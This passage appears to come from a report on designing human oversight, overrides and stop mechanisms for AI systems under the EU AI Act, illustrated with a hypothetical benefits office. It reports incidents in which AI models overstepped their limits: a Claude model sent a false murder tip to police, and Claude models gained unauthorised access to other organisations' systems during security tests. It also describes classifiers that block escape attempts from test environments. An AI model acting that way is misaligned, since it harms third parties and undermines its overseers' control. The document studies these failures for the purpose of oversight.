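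Counting hours that fall outside the window overstates how many reviews the team can do. If telephone duty keeps the caseworkers busy until 15:00, each has three hours for reviews before the payment run and two after it, so the team can do 45 reviews before the money goes out instead of 75.

### What driving research shows about reaction time

The 12 minutes is an average, which can mislead. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time also depends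 heavily on conditions. In one 2016 comparison, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Takeover times are also typically skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than the average. Liang and colleagues warn that planning around the mean leaves slower drivers without enough time. The office's review times may well be skewed too. A claim from someone with one employer might take eight minutes to review, and a self-employed claimant's might take forty. The tool is also weakest on irregular earnings. A caseworker who feels bound by the 12-minute average would therefore cut short the reviews most likely to uncover an error.

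Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time to allow for prediction errors and reduce pressure on the driver. From ten studies, they calculated that the recommended time budgets contained a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds. That ratio should not be applied to office work, but it is a reason to doubt a plan whose stages add up to exactly the time available.

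Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the takeover time, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They also note that prolonged passive monitoring can fatigue even people who aren't sleepy, leaving them less mental capacity to regain an understanding of the situation. An office that has one person watch a quiet screen for five hours should allow more time for that person to notice problems towards the end, or rotate the task.

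Driving research doesn't cover all of the time rule, because takeover time is usually measured from a request, after someone or something has already detected the problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines driver assistance on real roads, where drivers often intervene without a request. Because these takeovers have no obvious starting point, the study measures from the logged point at which the automation disengages. It also cites earlier work showing that takeover time alone doesn't establish that a takeover was safe, because mental load and understanding of the situation affect the quality of the takeover. A caseworker who must notice a wrong recommendation without an alert is in a similar position to these drivers, and the few seconds measured in simulators are little help in estimating how long noticing it will take.

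### How many alerts a person can handle

Industrial control rooms have working limits on how many alarms an operator should handle. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console, because an operator takes about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. It rates about two alarms in ten minutes as suboptimal and more than two as poor. More than ten in ten minutes is a "flood", a rate the operator can't manage effectively. The figures draw on EEMUA's guide and on ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm systems.

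Actual alarm rates have often been far higher than recommended. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. It warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 on an ordinary day and 8,500 during one incident.

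Before hiring more people, a deployer should find out which alerts are worth having. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent, which cut the average rate by 26 per cent. Operators still got about seven alarms every ten minutes, down from ten.

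The IChemE Safety Centre says that its benchmarks are for process industries with central control rooms and that others need to calibrate them. In the benefits office, each caseworker receives one recommendation every 7.5 minutes during review time, or 1.3 every ten minutes. That is only slightly above the industrial target, yet the team leaves 45 claims unreviewed, so the deployer has to measure how long its own reviews take. EEMUA has also revised its guide since these comparisons were made, publishing the fourth edition of *Alarm Systems* in November 2024.

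### When an automatic limit has to act first

Some systems, like Knight Capital's router, cause harm faster than any number of people could respond. A hypothetical retailer restocks its shops with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as software, accounts or payment systems. The agent places 40 orders a minute, each worth €200. One night, a faulty update makes it order goods that no shop has requested.

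The monitoring software raises an alert two minutes after the agent starts placing wrong orders. The person on duty notices the alert five minutes later and takes three minutes to decide to stop the agent, which halts a minute after that. In those eleven minutes the agent places 440 wrong orders, worth €88,000.

A more attentive person would help, but even someone who saw the alert immediately would let 240 orders through. If that person also decided instantly, the alert and the stop would still take three minutes together, enough time for 120 orders. If the retailer can tolerate only 50 wrong orders, it has 75 seconds to intervene, and the alert alone takes longer than that. Deployers can check for this problem by adding up the time taken by the stages that involve no human. If those stages use all the available time, neither training nor extra staff can make the intervention work.

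The retailer instead sets an automatic cap of 50 unconfirmed orders. The ordering software confirms an order by matching it to a shop's request, which normally takes a few seconds, so the count stays low. During the fault, no orders match, so the count reaches 50 after 75 seconds and the software blocks further orders, 45 seconds before the alert. The wrong orders are worth €10,000. The person on duty can then take ten minutes or an hour to investigate without adding to them, though the delay may leave some shelves empty.

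The cap would miss a fault that duplicated the shops' requests, because every wrong order would match a request and the count would never rise. A second limit on total daily spending would catch that, though later. A cap also needs something that software can count. The benefits office could block a day's suspensions if there were more than 150, but a cap can't be used to identify which of an ordinary day's 120 recommendations are unfair. A caseworker still has to review those, which takes twelve minutes each.

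Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, including many that were only informative. The official investigation recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant not depend on an operator responding to a control system alarm.

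Regulators allow people to be part of a safety function, but on conditions. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one function. If a company claims that this function reduces the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, HSE expects the function to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Deployers of AI systems have no such threshold, but they could borrow the idea that the more they rely on a person's reaction, the more evidence they should have that it will come in time.

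AI developers have also begun to put automatic limits first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program, called a classifier, that checks a model's actions as they happen for aggressive attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, so the action's success no longer depends on how fast that person reacts. This only works for attempts that the classifier detects, and some faults go undetected for much longer than eleven minutes.

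### When detection takes longest

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote on the form that it might have information about the case.

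Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although Landymore gives 8 October. If the earlier date is correct, the total delay was 81 days, and detection took almost nine-tenths of that time. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

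The tip did little damage because the website's automatic filter marked it as spam and the website never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four categories of unintended action and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it. Even a fast stop button would have made no difference, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until long after it was filtered.

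Deployers can easily leave detection time out of their estimates, because a drill usually starts when the alert goes off. Detection time depends on how often a person or system checks for faults. If the benefits office checks its logs on the first of each month, a fault that starts on the second can run for four weeks before anyone can notice it. If nobody is assigned to check, a fault can go undetected indefinitely.

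A single search may also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) found three of them. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic found it only after identifying that set in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this wider search found no further cases as serious. People reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have needed about 153,000 hours, so the deployer of a system on that scale has to rely on automated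 searches and check them for gaps.

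## Designing the override of a single decision

In the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker can spend 12 minutes on a careful review and still fail to change the payment if the software doesn't apply the decision. To design an override, the office has to know what stage an output has reached, who may change it at that stage, and what happens if nobody does.

### The states of a decision

A recommendation to suspend a claim can be in five states.

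| State | In the invented office | Who may change it | What the software must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The tool has recommended a suspension | Any caseworker | Keep it out of the payment system | The default rule decides |
| Held | A caseworker is waiting for a payslip | Caseworker or team leader | Keep paying the household and show the age of the hold | It lapses after five working days |
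| Released | A caseworker has confirmed the suspension | Caseworker or team leader, until 17:45 | Queue it for the payment run and allow withdrawal | It takes effect at 18:00 |
| In effect | The run has stopped the payment | Anyone with authority to reverse | List everything that the suspension set off | The household stays without money |
| Reversed | The office has restored the payment | Nobody, except through a new decision | Block a new suspension on the same evidence | Unfinished repairs go to the team leader |

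Few recommendations pass through all five. A caseworker can override one at any point before it takes effect, by replacing "suspend" with "continue".

The change from "released" to "in effect" needs the most care. If a caseworker edits a claim while the payment run is reading it, the screen may show "continue" after the run has read "suspend". The office avoids this by sending the payment system a fixed list at 17:45. From then on, the override button should open the reversal procedure, because a caseworker who gets a normal confirmation at 17:50 will assume the household will be paid.

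The software should also store the recommendation and the human decision in separate fields. If they share one, each override erases the recommendation it corrected, and the office can't work out later how often the tool was wrong.

### What happens if nobody acts

On an ordinary day the three caseworkers get through 75 of the 120 recommendations, and the software needs a rule for the other 45. It can let them take effect, let them lapse, or hold them until someone decides.

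If one recommendation in ten is wrong, letting all 45 take effect would wrongly stop four or five payments a day. Holding them keeps every claim in the queue but builds up a backlog. Letting the recommendations lapse avoids both problems, because everyone gets paid and the tool can propose the same suspension again with newer data. But a claim near the bottom of the ranking might lapse every day and never be reviewed.

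The choice depends on how the two kinds of error compare. Let *p* be the share of unreviewed recommendations that are wrong, *W* the harm of wrongly stopping a payment, and *C* the cost of wrongly making one. Letting suspensions take effect does less damage than paying only if

*p* × *W* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, *W* has to be less than nine times *C*. An office that can recover most overpayments but can't undo an eviction may well set *W* higher than that.

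According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 when it used travel records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. It stopped each payment immediately and then asked the claimant for evidence of living in the UK. If the claimant didn't reply within a month, HMRC ended the benefit. This was data matching, and HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend, but suspending first by default raises the same question.

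By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59 per cent of these claimants as eligible and 38 per cent of the claims as fraudulent or incorrect. The 59 per cent may include some people who weren't eligible, because HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. On these figures, suspending first was the better default only if wrongly stopping a family's benefit did less than two-thirds as much harm as wrongly paying one. HMRC had expected only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants.

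HMRC would have spared some of them by first checking payroll records for current UK employment, as it had in the pilot. There, the check removed 12 per cent of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. When HMRC restarted the process in March 2026, it restored the check and gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments.

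Letting an unreviewed output take effect suits cases where delay is harmful and correction is quick, such as blocking a bank card that may be stolen. A mixed rule is better for the benefits office. An unreviewed recommendation is held for five working days and then lapses. If 45 go unreviewed each day, the queue stops growing at 225. The team leader gets a list of the lapsed claims and can use it to track how many staff hours the office lacks.

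### Disregard, override and reverse need different software

Disregarding an output is the simplest of the three to build. The software must keep the unused recommendation out of the payment run. It must also record that someone set the recommendation aside, or the same claim will return to the queue the next day.

An override has to reach the system that pays, rejects or notifies. That usually means connecting two products from different suppliers, which costs money and is easy to leave out of a contract.

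The office can completely undo a suspension only if the software recorded, at the time, which letters it sent and which other bodies it informed.

A supplier may offer the first function but describe it as the second. The office can check by entering "continue" on a test claim and then looking up that claim in the payment system.

### Getting the override to where it counts

The UK Home Office lost this connection when it replaced a border control information system in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Users of the new system, Helios, couldn't amend records and had to report errors to whoever owned the source data, but the Home Office hadn't set up a dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. The UK's data protection regulator,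 the ICO, published these findings in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Staff did not get a temporary reporting system until October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 they had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Meanwhile, the errors could lead officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks.

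Corrections in Helios could only go through the owner of the data. The benefits office needs an override that changes tonight's payment immediately, and a separate report to the owner of the wage record so that the error doesn't produce another recommendation next month. Waiting for the owner to fix the record before paying the household would repeat the Home Office's mistake.

An override can also reach the payment system and then be overwritten. Suppose the tool reads a claim at 11:15, spends ten minutes recalculating, and writes "suspend" at 11:25. If a caseworker entered "continue" at 11:20, the tool replaces it with a result based on older information. Version numbers prevent this. Every change gives the claim a new version number, and the payment system accepts a change only if it includes the latest number. In this example, the tool read version 7 and the override created version 8,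 so the payment system rejects the tool's update.

Version numbers don't stop the tool from reading version 8 the next morning and making the same recommendation from the same faulty wage record. The override therefore needs a lock that stops automated runs from changing the decision. The lock shouldn't be permanent, because the claimant might later take a well-paid job. The office could tie it to the evidence the caseworker rejected. The old wage record then couldn't trigger another suspension, but a new one would create a new proposal that displays the earlier override.

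### One claim, found before and after the payment run

In a hypothetical case, the tool recommends at 09:00 suspending the claim of a part-time cleaner. The wage file shows earnings of €2,300 a month from a second employer. A caseworker opens the claim at 11:08, compares it with the payslips and finds that the wages belong to someone else with the same name and date of birth.

At 11:20 the caseworker changes "suspend" to "continue". A minute later the payment system confirms that it will pay €420 at 18:00. The caseworker reports the mismatched record to its owner. At 14:00 the tool processes the claim again, and the lock stops it from proposing the same suspension. The money goes out at 18:00. The review took 12 minutes.

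Now suppose nobody opens the claim and the office uses the "take effect" default. The claimant calls at 09:30 the next morning, after a rent payment has failed. The same 12-minute review finds the same error, but the suspension has already had other consequences.

| What the suspension set off | What the office does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant didn't receive €420 | Makes an emergency payment that arrives the same day | 15 minutes |
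| A letter demanded documents | Calls the claimant and withdraws the letter in writing | 15 minutes |
| An overnight notice led the housing office to pause rent support | Sends a correction and gets confirmation that support has resumed | 20 minutes |
| The bank charged €25 for the failed rent payment | Refunds the charge and writes to the landlord | 20 minutes |
| Any of these repairs could fail | Checks all of them two days later | 10 minutes |

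With the review, the reversal takes 92 minutes, nearly eight times as long as the override. The emergency payment should come first, because every hour without money can cause another failed payment. The office cannot undo the claimant's night of worry or the landlord's knowledge that the rent was late.

HMRC had to reverse suspensions on a much larger scale. It ran the payroll check retrospectively and by mid-November 2025 had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, about 40 per cent of those owed to eligible claimants, and backdated them, according to the National Audit Office. But HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout and could not say how long reinstatement took on average. HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. The low compensation is weak evidence that the harm was small, because claimants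 had to show financial loss or distress to receive any.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Busy caseworkers won't use even a well-connected override if it takes noticeably more effort than agreeing. The best-known example of this concern is the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, which recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will be tempted to rubber-stamp recommendations.

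The Home Office says in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) that IPIC applies business rules, is not trained on data and makes no decisions. It says a member of staff considers each recommendation, and that it encourages staff to reject any that are inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation and found support for it in the disclosed user guides. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not on how carefully officials review recommendations.

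Both accounts can be true, because the Home Office describes what officials are free to do and Privacy International describes which choice is less work. The separate entry in the casework system counts in the Home Office's favour, since it adds work to acceptance and gives officials another chance to reconsider. The lack of targets for acceptances is less reassuring, because any pressure to clear cases quickly would still favour the quicker choice.

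Some evidence comes from individual files. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International in connection with a later complaint to a UK regulator say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons, but they don't say how often. The tool is still current, as *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists it among those the Home Office is trialling or using.

Rejections show where the rules go wrong, which can be a sensible motive for asking staff to explain only those. But wrongly accepted recommendations show this too. The time limits also seem the wrong way round for a benefits office, where a caseworker needs at least as long to correct a wrongly accepted suspension as a wrongly rejected one.

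It is less clear how much one extra step discourages overrides. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with an AI diagnosis tool, adding a confirmation step to overrides sharply increased acceptance of the tool's recommendations. But the psychologists were also simulated, and the model assumed that a small required click discourages people from departing from a recommendation, so the result can't confirm that real users would respond this way.

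### Four ways to even out the effort

The most direct remedy is to ask for reasons whichever way the caseworker decides. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students at a US university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half also had to justify every choice in writing.

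Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among the others. They accepted 86 per cent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 per cent among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant, so they didn't become more suspicious in general. No group had to justify only its rejections, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of IPIC's arrangement.

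The improvement took about 22 more seconds per decision. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. If that held in the benefits office, reasons for 75 reviews would take 27 minutes a day, as long as two claims take. Many of the reasons were also poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same words into every rejection. A deployer shouldn't treat a full column of reasons as evidence of careful review.

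The office could also have caseworkers reach a judgement before they see the tool's output. This would add little work, because caseworkers already calculate the entitlement from payslips. The screen would only have to hide the recommendation until they enter a result. But every claim in the queue is there because the tool recommended a suspension, so caseworkers would already know the recommendation. The office would have to mix in claims that the tool didn't flag. If these made up a tenth of the files, they would take up seven or eight of the day's 75 reviews.

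People can also become reluctant to change their first judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI before seeing its prediction. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42 per cent lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. This held after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people who were wrong were harder to correct. Prompting people to reflect may help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier work on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

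To save time, the software could ask for a written reason in only one decision out of five, chosen at random after the caseworker has clicked, with the same odds for acceptances and rejections. That would take the invented office between five and six minutes a day. But if reasons work because people have to think of one before each choice, asking afterwards and only occasionally may be much less effective. Tao and colleagues tested reasons for every decision, so the office would have to run its own comparison.

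Second review takes the most time of the four. Repeating a tenth of the 75 reviews takes 90 minutes, a tenth of the team's day. The second caseworker should not see the first one's decision, or they may simply approve it. The office also has to sample both acceptances and overrides. A rule that sends every override to a manager but no acceptances brings back the imbalance and makes it worse, because each override then takes a manager's time as well as the caseworker's.

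There is little evidence on how long such measures stay effective. The students made their choices in a single class, whereas caseworkers would give reasons every day for years. In one of the longer studies, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. They distinguish features of oversight work that interface design can support from others that it can't. In the benefits office, a better interface won't make up for a shortage of caseworkers.

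### Whether overrides improve decisions

Some people object that easy overrides replace a consistent system with tired, biased or overconfident humans, and they are partly right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes corrective overrides, which reject wrong AI advice, from detrimental overrides, which reject correct advice. A total count of overrides does not separate the two.

Because most outputs are usually right, even a small rate of wrong overrides can cancel the benefit of the correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewed recommendations in the office are wrong, and caseworkers correct six of them. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the results are worse overall once caseworkers also change seven of the 90 correct recommendations. If a wrongful suspension does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the six corrections outweigh up to 17 needless overrides.

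People sometimes override good advice with worse answers of their own. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. When the experiment made them more concerned about their image, they followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and replaced them with answers that were right only about 25 per cent of the time.

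*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In a 2019 laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The review also reports that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, which suggests that bias may explain some departures from the recommendations.

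But some judges perform better than others. In the review, adding information to a predictive model made it better at predicting the decisions of outperforming judges and worse at predicting those of underperforming judges. The better judges may have been using relevant facts, while the others were responding to something else. HMRC's payroll check fits this explanation, since it corrected thousands of suspensions by adding a fact about employment that the travel data didn't contain.

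People's motives also affect how well they override AI advice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering money for correct answers made people more likely to override the advice and improved their accuracy. Wanting to look good, however, led to worse overrides. A manager who publishes a league table of caseworkers' override rates risks making them care more about how they look. Feedback on whether their decisions turned out to be correct is safer.

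Making overrides harder in order to reduce human error would also discourage the overrides that correct the tool's mistakes. The office can instead ask caseworkers who override the tool to select the information they had that the tool lacked, such as a payslip, a telephone call or a mistaken identity. Caseworkers who accept the tool's recommendation can select the deciding evidence in the same way. The team leader can then compare decisions based on similar evidence. If caseworkers continue payments more readily for some groups of claimants than for others whose payslips show the same thing, the office has found a bias, which it can correct while still letting caseworkers stop wrongful suspensions.

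## Designing the stop of a whole system

Overrides correct decisions one at a time, or a few dozen together. If the system itself is faulty, it goes on producing wrong outputs, and the deployer has to stop it or the part that is failing. Article 14 requires a stop but leaves most of its design open. The deployer has to settle seven questions, preferably with the provider and before anything goes wrong:

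1. What does the stop halt?
2. Who may trigger it?
3. On what evidence?
4. What is the safe state?
5. What replaces the system in the meantime?
6. How does anyone know that the system has stopped?
7. What must be true before it restarts?

Few laws set out how to stop a whole AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, including the AI Act, provide a way to stop a system in operation, and the AI Act doesn't specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress introduced several bills on stopping or controlling AI systems between July and September 2026. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that it is still unclear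 who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device. It needs a technical way to interrupt the system, someone with the authority to use it, and agreement on what evidence justifies using it. It also needs a rule about whose knowledge counts, because the person who sees the danger often lacks the authority to act on it.

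### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out how often stops happen, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and personally decided many of the hard cases.

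AI turned out to be incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. (Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.) The other 241 systems did stop, mostly because an institution stepped in:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a public authority | 58 |
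| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but, according to Perez's coding, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among the 35 of these cases that involved highly autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and robots, however, technology was missing in 30.

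Deployers can learn the most from the 340 unused stops. Missing legal authority often means that nobody could make an operator use a stop it already had, but a deployer can give its own staff permission to stop its own tool.

The coding is less certain than these exact counts imply. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on the feasibility of a stop in only 60 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those results are 0.46 and 0.32. The models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

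The split between law and technology is the weakest result. The coding rules treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez used that rule to settle 78 of the 506 cases, and counting those as technical would cut the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent. The models also applied the rule themselves in many other cases. The finding that 80 per cent of incidents had no stop is more reliable, since the figure is 83 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But it covers only reported incidents, and when someone stops a system before it does harm, there is usually nothing to report.

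### What to stop

A stop can halt one function of a system, its use on one group of people, its use at one site, or the whole system. Regulators of driverless and driver-assistance technology have used both ends of this range. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Two months later, Tesla recalled two million cars over their Autosteer feature through a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

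A narrow stop disrupts less of what should keep running, but the operator needs information that separates the part to stop from the rest. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

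The invented benefits office could have the same problem on a smaller scale. On the morning of the doubled wage file, 40 of the 120 recommendations were wrong. If the tool labels each recommendation with the records behind it, the office can stop only those that rely on the wage file, and caseworkers can carry on with the other 80. Without the labels, it would have to stop all 120. The office should therefore list the partial stops it might want and check that the software stores the information each one needs. Some of that information, such as nationality, is sensitive, and collecting it about everyone in case it is needed may be worse than an occasional stop that is too wide.

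### Where the stop acts, and who controls it

The deployer also has to choose where in the technology the stop acts. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes several levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has its own "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. A stop can be precise or blunt at any level. A network stop might block one address or many, and an infrastructure stop might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

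Perez maps six places where someone could halt an AI agent. A deployer usually controls only one or two of them.

| Where | What a stop there does | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Cuts the agent off from a tool | Attempts through another tool | Deployer |
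| The server running the agent's program | Shuts the program down | A restart on another server | Deployer or cloud company |
| The servers running the model | Ends the model's answers | The program, with its requests under way | Model provider |
| The chips | Withholds computing power | Chips the operator already has | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Turns the equipment off | Everything the agent has already set off elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

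A deployer that rents a model can end its own use of it, but can't switch it off for other customers. The deployer also controls the systems that receive the outputs, and for the benefits office these are the most useful place to stop the tool. If the payment system rejects every change from the tool, no new suspension takes effect, whatever is happening on the supplier's servers.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A deployer can establish whom to contact, and how, in advance. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance for compliance but, as Perez notes, does not specify what they owe each other in a stop. The office's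 contract should therefore include a telephone number that someone answers until the 18:00 payment run and a maximum time for the supplier to act.

### Who may stop the system

Anyone may press the emergency stop on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe, but bystanders don't always press it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes, Perez reports. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but the first shows that permission and a marked button may not be enough to get people to act.

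A needless shutdown at an oil refinery is expensive and can be dangerous, so California divides the authority over shutdowns. Any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order it.

The benefits office could divide the authority to stop the tool by how much damage a mistaken stop would do. Holding all new suspensions until the next morning would do little harm, so any caseworker could do it without asking. Only the team leader or a deputy could turn the tool off for longer. The office should also make restarting harder than stopping, for instance by letting only the head of the office do it. Otherwise, a colleague worried about the backlog could undo the stop within minutes.

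The control also has to check who is using it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. In the benefits office, the caseworker's normal login is enough. A second password would do more harm than good if nobody could remember it in an emergency.

### How much evidence is enough

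People can see the evidence and still not recognise a reason to stop. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment, and staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. A written threshold for stopping helps because staff can act without first deciding what the cause is.

The benefits office could base its threshold on the first ten recommendations that caseworkers review each morning, taken in random order. On a normal day, one recommendation in ten is wrong. Suppose a serious fault makes half of them wrong.

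| Hold new suspensions if | Needless holds on normal days | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of the first 10 are wrong | About 3 a year | 83% |
| At least 5 of the first 10 are wrong | About 1 every two and a half years | 62% |

The lower threshold is better here, because a needless hold delays suspensions by a day, while a missed fault could leave dozens of households without their payment. Three caseworkers can review ten claims in under an hour, so the office would know the result well before 18:00. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they may cluster, for example when one employer reports its wages late, which would make needless holds somewhat more common than the table shows.

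Switching the tool off for a week should take stronger evidence than holding its recommendations for a day. The office can start with the hold and use the time to find out whether it needs to switch the tool off.

The office's own reviews are especially valuable evidence because the supplier provides much of the office's other information and also writes the instructions for monitoring the tool. Perez criticises the Act for giving deployers no independent means of finding the risks that would oblige them to suspend use.

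### Why cutting the power can be unsafe

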